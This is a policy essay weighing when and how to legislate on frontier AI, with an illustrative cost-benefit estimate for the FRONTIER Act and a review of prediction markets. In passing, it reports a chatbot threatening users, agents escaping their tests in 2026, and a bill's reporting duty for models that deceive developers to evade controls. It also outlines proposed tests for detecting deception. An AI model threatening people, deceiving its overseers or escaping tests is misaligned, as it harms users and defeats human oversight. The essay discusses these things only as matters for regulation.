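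If Congress waits to legislate now, companies still face pressure from officials, but without a statute that sets out what they must prove or how they can appeal. This gives even sceptics of regulation a strong reason to want a law. Rinehart (2026) writes in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* that free deployment is giving way to "an ad hoc licensing regime". President Trump's order of 2 June called its testing scheme voluntary, but Reddy reports in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had used the scheme to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. Ball's June essay called the arrangement de facto licensing.

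### How much evidence a law should need

People who disagree about when to legislate partly disagree about how much evidence a law needs. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and fifteen others argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. They also wanted a blueprint that matches policies to different conditions, so that a government would know in advance how to respond.

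Casper and colleagues think the standard of evidence for a law should depend on the kind of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies can sell. A process rule covers how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition labels does for food companies. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because that rule will produce some of the missing evidence.

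They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and the United States only one, a government AI institute. State laws have since filled some of the American gaps.

Casper and colleagues also argue that existing evidence understates the danger. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, because a report would not have helped its public relations. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years asking for more research. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not list. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they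 don't make the proposed standard wrong.

Some simple arithmetic shows how both camps could be right. Suppose a rule brings a net benefit *B* if a danger is real and a net cost *C* if it isn't, and legislators think the danger is real with probability *p*. Passing the rule is better than doing nothing if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

A hypothetical disclosure law would bring $190 million if the danger is real and waste $10 million if it isn't, so it is worth passing if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5 percent. For a licensing law that would bring $1 billion or waste $1 billion, that chance must exceed 50 percent. Bommasani and his co-authors were mainly concerned with laws that have a large *C*, and Casper and colleagues with laws that have a small *C*.

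The formula leaves out the option of waiting to learn more about *p*. While a legislature waits, the people whom the danger might hurt bear the risk, whereas acting early shifts the risk to companies and their customers, who are burdened by an unnecessary law if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Choosing a standard of proof therefore means choosing who takes the risk, and that choice can't be settled by more research.

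Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", because a process rule that starts cheap can become expensive. American environmental review is also a process rule, and Dickinson and Frazier say an average impact statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million, with little information on what the public gets in return.

The two camps are closer in practice than they sound. California's expert study, led by Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, favored the kind of disclosure that Casper and colleagues want. The three leaders also wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with Bommasani, according to the references in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

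A power to block models is surely "highly committal", though they could still disagree about that. The evidence for it must therefore meet the higher standard, and Amodei thinks it now does. Mythos is good evidence about cyberattacks, but Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious loss of control may not be far behind. The agents that escaped their tests in July 2026 strengthened the case on loss of control, while the case on biological risks still depended more on forecasts. Someone who applied a strict standard could accept a power to block models for cyber risks and refuse it for biological ones.

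### Why statutes persist

Repealing a federal law in the United States usually takes as many votes as passing one, and the president's signature again. A majority that regrets a law may be unable to repeal it, because a minority too small to have passed the law can still be large enough to block its repeal. Fixing an old law also takes time that members of Congress could spend on new bills, which usually bring them more credit.

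Companies also adapt to a law by changing their products and hiring compliance staff. Dickinson and Frazier point out that the resulting compliance industry develops its own constituency. Firms that have already paid to comply may not want to spare new competitors the expense.

Mistakes in regulating a large market can spread beyond it. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of California's flammability standard for furniture, which became a national standard in practice. Manufacturers everywhere added flame retardants that might be toxic. A state bureau, not the legislature, adopted the standard in 1975 under delegated powers, and the bureau took until 2013 to replace the test that had encouraged the chemicals. Delegated rules are easier to change than statutes, but someone still has to decide to change them.

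A law's persistence also has benefits. Auditors and testing laboratories will invest in staff only if they expect the rules to last, and a safety law that any new majority could drop would not protect anyone for long.

### Tools for correction

A sunset clause makes supporters of a law win another vote to keep it. For the USA PATRIOT Act, these votes mostly led to routine renewal, but one led to real revision when damaging new evidence had come out shortly before the deadline. In 2001 Congress gave 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it then extended the other two several times with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the next deadline came in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

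A sunset clause can also end a law that works. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had support from members of both parties, but it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. The House's June 2026 draft had the same weakness, since its safety duties would have expired along with its preemption of state law.

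Texas gives its sunsets more support, through a commission with its own staff. The commission reviews each state agency, usually every 12 years, before the agency's legal authority runs out. Legislators have abolished or merged more than 80 agencies since the late 1970s. Many other states passed sunset laws around the same time, but some later dropped them, partly because the reviews took so much work. We can't isolate the effect of an expiry date from these examples, because legislators are more likely to put one on a law they already doubt.

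**Mandatory reviews** are gentler, since the law stays in force whatever the review finds. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined nine agencies that had reviewed existing rules more than 1,300 times in six years. Reviews required by law most often led to no changes, while voluntary reviews led to action more often, perhaps because officials picked rules they already suspected of having problems. Dickinson and Frazier want a statute to specify who does the review, what they measure, and which findings trigger revision or repeal. Without those triggers, a critical review is easy to ignore.

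They also recommend sunrise clauses, which delay a law until regulators are ready to enforce it. Such a clause could have made the EU's last-minute Omnibus unnecessary, and Colorado got some of the same benefit by postponing its act. But opponents who can't defeat a law might underfund the agency so that the law never takes effect.

**Delegated rules and updatable thresholds.** If an agency can change a definition, legislators don't have to pass a new statute to correct a mistake in it. Winter and Bullock illustrate this with SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Although that figure leaves out earlier research, the bill would not have covered the model.

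Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think the sponsors probably added the fixed cost limit to reassure start-ups. People who distrust an agency want a promise that the agency can't rewrite, so a bill's sponsors may have to give up flexibility to win votes.

Updating a number also can't fix a law built on the wrong concept, as the old limits on supercomputer exports showed. The EU can easily change the AI Act's compute threshold, but it would need a new law to shift the Act's focus from models to the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock say the focus on models has already made it unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

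Delegation has its own problems. Agencies usually ask for public comments on draft rules, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a risk called information capture, in which regulated companies gain control of decisions through the volume and complexity of their submissions. The Supreme Court has also limited how much power Congress can give agencies, so courts might strike down the most flexible parts of a law.

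**A law could tie a company's duties to test results.** The company would have to add specific protections once tests showed that its model could, say, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic's 2024 article described the company's own safety policy as a prototype. This approach is attractive because legislators don't have to predict when a danger will arrive, and developers of harmless models pay for little beyond the tests. Given the disagreement about evidence, a law could require tests for all four of Amodei's dangers but let the government block a model only when the results are bad enough.

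This approach depends on the tests, which may miss an ability or measure one that turns out not to matter, as Amodei's complaint about fixed lists suggests. The developer also has the strongest reason to dispute a result just when its model becomes valuable. For the approach to work, someone independent has to run or check the tests, and an agency has to be able to replace the tests.

### The arithmetic of repair

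A short calculation shows how much correction can matter. Suppose a share *g* of a legislature's AI laws is good. In each session, legislators repair a bad law with probability *r*, and a good law goes bad with probability *w*, either because someone amends it badly or because the technology changes. After the session, the share of good laws is

*g*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *g*)*r*.

If 30 percent of the laws are good at the start, *r* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.1, the share of good laws after one session is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, or 48 percent. It reaches 59 percent after the second session and 65 percent after the third. If *r* is only 0.05, the share after three sessions is 31 percent, barely above the starting 30 percent.

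If *r* and *w* stay the same, the share moves towards *r* / (*r* + *w*), whatever its starting value. After *n* sessions, its distance from that level is the original distance multiplied by (1 − *r* − *w*)^*n*. The table compares several legislatures using this formula, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of repair (*r*) | Chance of going bad (*w*) | Good laws at the start | After three sessions | In the long run |
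|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 30% | 65% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 30% | 31% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% | 56% | 60% |

A legislature that starts with 50 percent good laws but rarely repairs bad ones soon does worse than one that starts with 30 percent and repairs bad ones often. The last two rows show the possible effects of a sunset clause. If it doubles the chance of repairing a bad law (*r*) from 0.05 to 0.1, but also doubles the chance of losing a good one from 0.1 to 0.2, it achieves almost nothing. If it instead raises *r* to 0.3, with the same increase in the chance of losing a good law, it helps a lot. A correction tool is therefore useful only if it raises the chance of repairing bad laws by a larger factor than the chance of losing good ones, which is a reason to combine expiry dates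 with independent reviews.

The formula treats every law as either good or bad, but legislators often fix a small fault and leave the central one alone. It also holds *r* constant, although repairs tend to come in bursts after a scandal or a change of majority. Finally, it assumes that laws go wrong independently, which is unlikely for laws that states have copied from each other.

The formula also counts laws without measuring the damage they do. A bad law lasts a little over three sessions on average when *r* is 0.3, and 20 when *r* is 0.05. People live with its effects during that time, and no later amendment can reverse a catastrophe that a better law would have prevented. The value of *w* is uncertain too, and could be well above 0.1 a year for a law that depends on a fixed compute threshold.

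## How to put odds on a good outcome

A bill can have real faults and still be worth passing, if the good it might do is large enough. Judging it means estimating how likely the law is to do more good than harm, and how large the good or the harm would be. These steps put the evidence in a usable order:

1. Name the counterfactual. Write down what would happen without the bill, including state laws, later bills and action by the executive.
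2. Start from a base rate for earlier laws.
3. Adjust it for the legislature, if this one responds to evidence better or worse than most.
4. Adjust it again for the wording, after testing the definitions on real systems.
5. Estimate how quickly legislators would repair a bad version, which determines how long it would do harm.
6. Estimate the sizes of the benefit and the harm, and check whether the chance of a good law is high enough to justify the risk.

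### The break-even chance

Let *p* be the chance that the law does more good than harm, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the harm if it doesn't. The expected result is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. By the same algebra as in the comparison of disclosure and licensing laws, it is positive if

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* is 10 and *H* is 5, the law needs at least a 5/15, or one in three, chance of turning out well. If *B* is 10 and *H* is 20, it needs at least a 20/30, or two in three, chance. Two legislators who both think a bill is as likely to be bad as good can vote differently without either making a mistake if they expect different amounts of harm.

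Some laws neither help nor harm, so *p* should exclude them. If a bill has a 40 percent chance of helping, a 20 percent chance of doing harm and a 40 percent chance of changing nothing, *p* is 40/60, or 67 percent.

### A worked estimate for the FRONTIER Act

The example covers the bill as introduced in July 2026, because the November revision has no public text. It uses a five-year horizon, and all its numbers are illustrative except the historical range.

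Without the bill, California, New York and Illinois would keep enforcing their frontier laws, and the federal government could still use export controls against a model. *B* and *H* therefore count only what the bill would change.

The record of earlier laws suggested that 10 to 45 percent do lasting net harm, so 55 to 90 percent don't. The example starts with a 70 percent chance of a good outcome, which is a little high because some of the harmless laws were probably useless.

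The adjustments are easiest to make with odds. A 70 percent chance is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Multiplying the odds by a factor above 1 raises the chance, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back to a probability. The formula for how a legislature selects bills works the same way, but the base rate comes from laws that had already passed, so it already reflects how a typical legislature selects bills, and the factor should reflect only how Congress differs. The sponsors improved their draft between June and July, which justifies a factor of about 1.2.

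A reader can judge the wording only from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models that companies use only internally, which counts in its favor. But in the review of thresholds required every two years, the responsible official decides only whether to raise them, even though the same section requires the official to take more efficient algorithms into account. The definition of an affiliate mentions only companies linked through an intermediary, so read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. That matters because affiliates count towards the revenue and spending tests.

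The bill also requires outside assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That judgment is much like the one in this example. A developer with a very valuable model could use this standard to defend a large risk. Congress could fix the affiliate definition with a few words, but the assessors' standard is harder to fix, so the example multiplies the odds by 0.8.

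The good and bad adjustments almost cancel out, leaving odds of 2.33 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 2.24, or a *p* of 69 percent.

A bad law does harm until it is corrected. Officials would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made the assessor's methods obsolete. But only Congress could lower a threshold. If a bad law has a 15 percent chance of being corrected after each year, it does harm for an average of 1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + 0.85⁴ = 3.7 of the five years.

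To estimate the benefit, suppose a frontier AI catastrophe costing $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a good version of the law cuts that chance by a tenth. The law then prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year, or $5 billion over five years. A handful of companies each paying $20 million a year for evaluations would reduce the net benefit only slightly.

Suppose the harm from a bad version is $1 billion a year in delayed products, wasted work and lost state protections. The loss of state protections is a serious concern. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns that a federal law that requires basic disclosure and stops states from going further could lead to "a dangerous trajectory of inaction". The bill bars "new" state obligations, but the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names existing laws in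 California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. A gap in protection could also open, because large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their replacements are ready.

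Over 3.7 years the harm comes to $3.7 billion. To break even, the bill needs a 43 percent chance of a good outcome (3.7 / 8.7), and its estimated chance is 69 percent. The expected result is a gain of about $2.3 billion (0.69 × 5 − 0.31 × 3.7).

The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable | Expected result |
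|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of a good law | 55% | 70% | 90% | $1.0 to $4.1 billion |
| Congress compared with a typical legislature | × 1 | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | $2.0 to $2.7 billion |
| Wording | × 0.5 | × 0.8 | × 1.2 | $1.4 to $3.0 billion |
| Chance of repair after each year | 5% | 15% | 30% | $2.1 to $2.6 billion |
| Yearly harm from a bad version | $3 billion | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0 to $3.1 billion |
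| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | −$0.5 to $16.1 billion |

With every input at its unfavourable value the bill loses $8.0 billion, and with every input at its favourable value it gains $23.5 billion.

The chance of catastrophe affects the answer most, partly because it has the widest range in the table. That range reflects how much people disagree about it. At 0.2 percent a year, the benefit falls to $1 billion and the bill would need a 79 percent chance of being good.

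How much the chance of repair matters depends on the other inputs. With some inputs it seems to matter little, but if a bad version of the law does $3 billion of harm a year, raising the chance of repair from 5 to 30 percent turns an expected loss of $0.7 billion into an expected gain of $0.9 billion.

As Winter and Bullock argue, high stakes justify almost any measure known to help. But a bad law can also raise the risk of catastrophe, in which case higher stakes increase both *H* and *B*. If the good version cuts the risk by a tenth and the bad version raises it by a tenth, the break-even chance is 43 percent whether the yearly risk is 1 percent or 5 percent.

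### Passing the bill now or waiting for an incident

In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The alternative is to wait for a later law, perhaps after a worse incident. In the next table, I assume the later law would start after two years and so operate for three of the five. The numbers are again illustrative, and I use the middle value for anything not mentioned.

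| Choice | Expected result over five years |
|---|---|
| Pass the bill now and keep it | $2.3 billion |
| Wait for a careful law of the same strength, certain to pass and 80% likely to be good | $1.9 billion |
| Wait for a hasty law of the same strength, certain to pass and 50% likely to be good | $0.2 billion |
| Wait for a stronger law that cuts the risk by a quarter, 50% likely to pass and 70% likely to be good | $2.2 billion |
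| Pass the bill now, with the same 50% chance that the stronger law replaces it | $3.8 billion |

Waiting for a later law of the same strength is the better choice only if that law is certain to pass and at least 88 percent likely to be good. Waiting looks much better if an incident would make Congress willing to pass a stronger law. Even then, it is best to pass the bill now, as long as that doesn't make the stronger law less likely.

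That condition is the weak point, because a first law can satisfy legislators and give companies a stake in keeping it. The later law is also hard to predict. Crowell & Moring lists candidates ranging from Senator Mark Warner's plan for model testing led by a federal standards agency to a bill Representative Ro Khanna is planning that would ban models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist. These would have very different values of *B* and *H*.

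If the first estimate had been negative, waiting would be better than passing the bill, because doing nothing scores zero in this comparison. That zero can mislead, because people still face the full risk of catastrophe while Congress waits. The calculation leaves this risk out only because it measures changes relative to doing nothing.

### Mistakes that spoil an estimate

Critics can easily count one weakness twice. A critic might mark the FRONTIER Act down for a threshold that officials can't lower, then mark Congress down for failing to notice the problem. If each deduction multiplies the odds by 0.8, a 70 percent chance falls to 60 percent when it should have fallen only to 65. General complaints about legislators' ignorance are a worse form of double counting, because the base rate already includes laws written by legislators with the same weakness.

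Some risks also share a cause. Suppose a bill's reporting rules, audits and emergency powers each have a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three work is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, and the chance that all three fail is under 1 percent. But in the FRONTIER Act, all three apply only to models above the compute threshold. If the only way they can fail is that dangerous models stay below that threshold, they fail together. The chance that all three work then rises to 80 percent, and the chance that all three fail rises to 20 percent. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of partial failure and understates the chance of total failure.

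A bill's sponsors are a poor guide to its quality. Crowell & Moring count 11 cosponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, which is some evidence about its chance of passing but very little about whether it covers the right models. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead with her revision without Obernolte. If she does, his absence should not change the score its wording gets. Sponsorship is still a reason to read certain clauses more closely, especially those that would benefit a supporter.

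**Rare but extreme harms** can change the answer even when the typical harm is small. In the example, a bad version of the bill does $3.7 billion of harm. Suppose that in one case out of a hundred it instead does $500 billion, because it locks a society into a bad arrangement that nobody can undo, as Dean Ball fears. The average harm then rises to $8.7 billion, and the break-even chance rises from 43 to 63 percent, which the bill still clears, but only just.

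Winter and Bullock give nuclear energy as a possible precedent. Heavy regulation arguably kept nuclear power too expensive to replace dirtier fuels, and they think the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people early. Even a much lower figure would exceed the compliance costs that most studies of regulation count. Leaving out either the disasters a law might cause or those it might prevent would bias the estimate. In the example, nearly all of the FRONTIER Act's value comes from preventing an event that probably won't happen.

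False precision is the easiest mistake to spot. The trade group CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. If that effect were half as large, the estimated saving would fall by about $280 billion. The $2.3 billion result for the FRONTIER Act deserves no more trust. Its inputs support only a rough conclusion, which is that the Act is probably worth passing unless the risk of catastrophe is very low or a bad version would do a lot of damage.

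### What published forecasts show

In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. His examples included testing a model in a simulation, altering its internal numbers and then questioning it, and making many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the others. He also wrote a question about this on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money. A February 2026 copy of the Manifold page *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* lists his as a related question, at 82 percent.

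Nobody can grade the forecast until 2035 or until such rules appear. A standard method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 60 percent would score 0.16 after a yes and 0.36 after a no, a forecast of 90 percent would score 0.01 or 0.81, and a forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 either way. Barnett's range is so wide that its two ends would get quite different scores, and even a good score on one question would show little about his judgment.

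Barnett's forecast looks reasonable so far, but it hasn't been confirmed. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The act doesn't require any of the tests he described, though officials could add some when they set minimum requirements.

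The forecast comes closer to measuring quality than most because it requires sensible rules of a particular kind, but it doesn't measure whether those rules work. One reader of Barnett's essay bet on yes while expecting the problem of deceptive models to remain mostly unsolved in 2035. The same reader pointed out that the market can't test Barnett's claim that good rules would come by default, because AI safety advocates will keep lobbying for them. Barnett replied that predicting a world without their efforts had little value, since advocates would almost certainly keep lobbying.

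Shorter-term forecasts are less informative about the quality of laws. Polymarket, where people bet real money, has a question on whether a federal AI safety bill will become law by the end of 2026. The price implied a chance of about 28 percent in mid-May, according to a copy of *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027*. Miller (2026) reports in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* that it was 13 percent by 30 May. Manifold had a question on whether a federal law would preempt state AI regulation by 3 January 2027. The estimate was 38 percent in a copy from November 2025 and 24 percent in a copy from March 2026. All these figures predate the Hugging Face breach and the elections.

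| Event | Forecast | What a yes would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for uncovering AI deception before 2035 | 60–90% (Barnett); 82% (Manifold) | Whether the tests catch deception |
| Testing requirements for frontier models by 2028 | 82% (Manifold) | Whether a bad result has consequences |
| Incident reporting by 2028 | 83% (Manifold) | Whether anyone acts on the reports |
| Licences for frontier models by 2028 | 49% (Manifold) | Whether licences stop dangerous models or small rivals |
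| Preemption of state AI laws by 3 January 2027 | 38%, then 24% (Manifold) | Whether the federal rules are better than what they replace |
| Federal AI safety law by the end of 2026 | 28%, then 13% (Polymarket) | Whether the law is any good |

The exact wording of a question matters a great deal. Polymarket's question would resolve to yes if the law contained any one of several provisions, such as a limit on training or a requirement for human oversight, however badly Congress drafted it. Manifold's preemption question would count a law that only penalised states for regulating AI, or one that overrode only some kinds of AI rules. People can disagree even about plain facts. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes traders arguing over whether Polymarket's own American platform had gone "live" when the company opened it to a few testers. People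 will find it much harder to agree on whether a law contains "sensible requirements".

Many of these markets are also small, so a price may reflect one person's opinion. Orrery's *The market moved* recorded a seven-point drop in the Polymarket price in one day, with trading volume of about $151. Manifold's preemption question had six traders when its price was 38 percent and 13 when it was 24 percent.

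With under a month left in the year, the Polymarket question will probably resolve to no. That would favor the 13 percent forecast over the 28 percent one, but only slightly, since an event with a 28 percent chance usually doesn't happen. Both forecasts help in judging the counterfactual, because anyone who wants to wait for a better law has to estimate how likely Congress is to pass one. They don't belong in the estimate of *p*, which concerns how a law would turn out if it passed.

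### Whether the numbers only dress up opinions

Anyone who fills in such a table can get the answer they want. A person who dislikes the FRONTIER Act can enter a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, find an expected loss of $0.5 billion, and present an opinion they already held as a calculation. Of the inputs in the example, only the starting range comes from real laws, and it is based on just eight. The arithmetic adds no evidence, and it can do harm if readers trust the number more than they would have trusted the opinion behind it.

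Writing down the inputs lets people see where they differ. Suppose one legislator puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and another at 0.2 percent, and they agree on everything else. The first expects a gain of $16.1 billion and the second a loss of $0.5 billion. They could argue over definitions for months without resolving their disagreement, because the second would still expect a small loss even with the most favourable wording in the table.

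Amendments that reduce the harm from a bad version work better. If they cut that harm from $1 billion a year to $0.3 billion, for example by protecting stricter state laws, the second legislator expects a gain of about $0.3 billion. Both legislators can then vote for the bill even though they still disagree completely about the danger. If they had disagreed about the wording, they could have settled much of that disagreement by reading the text together.
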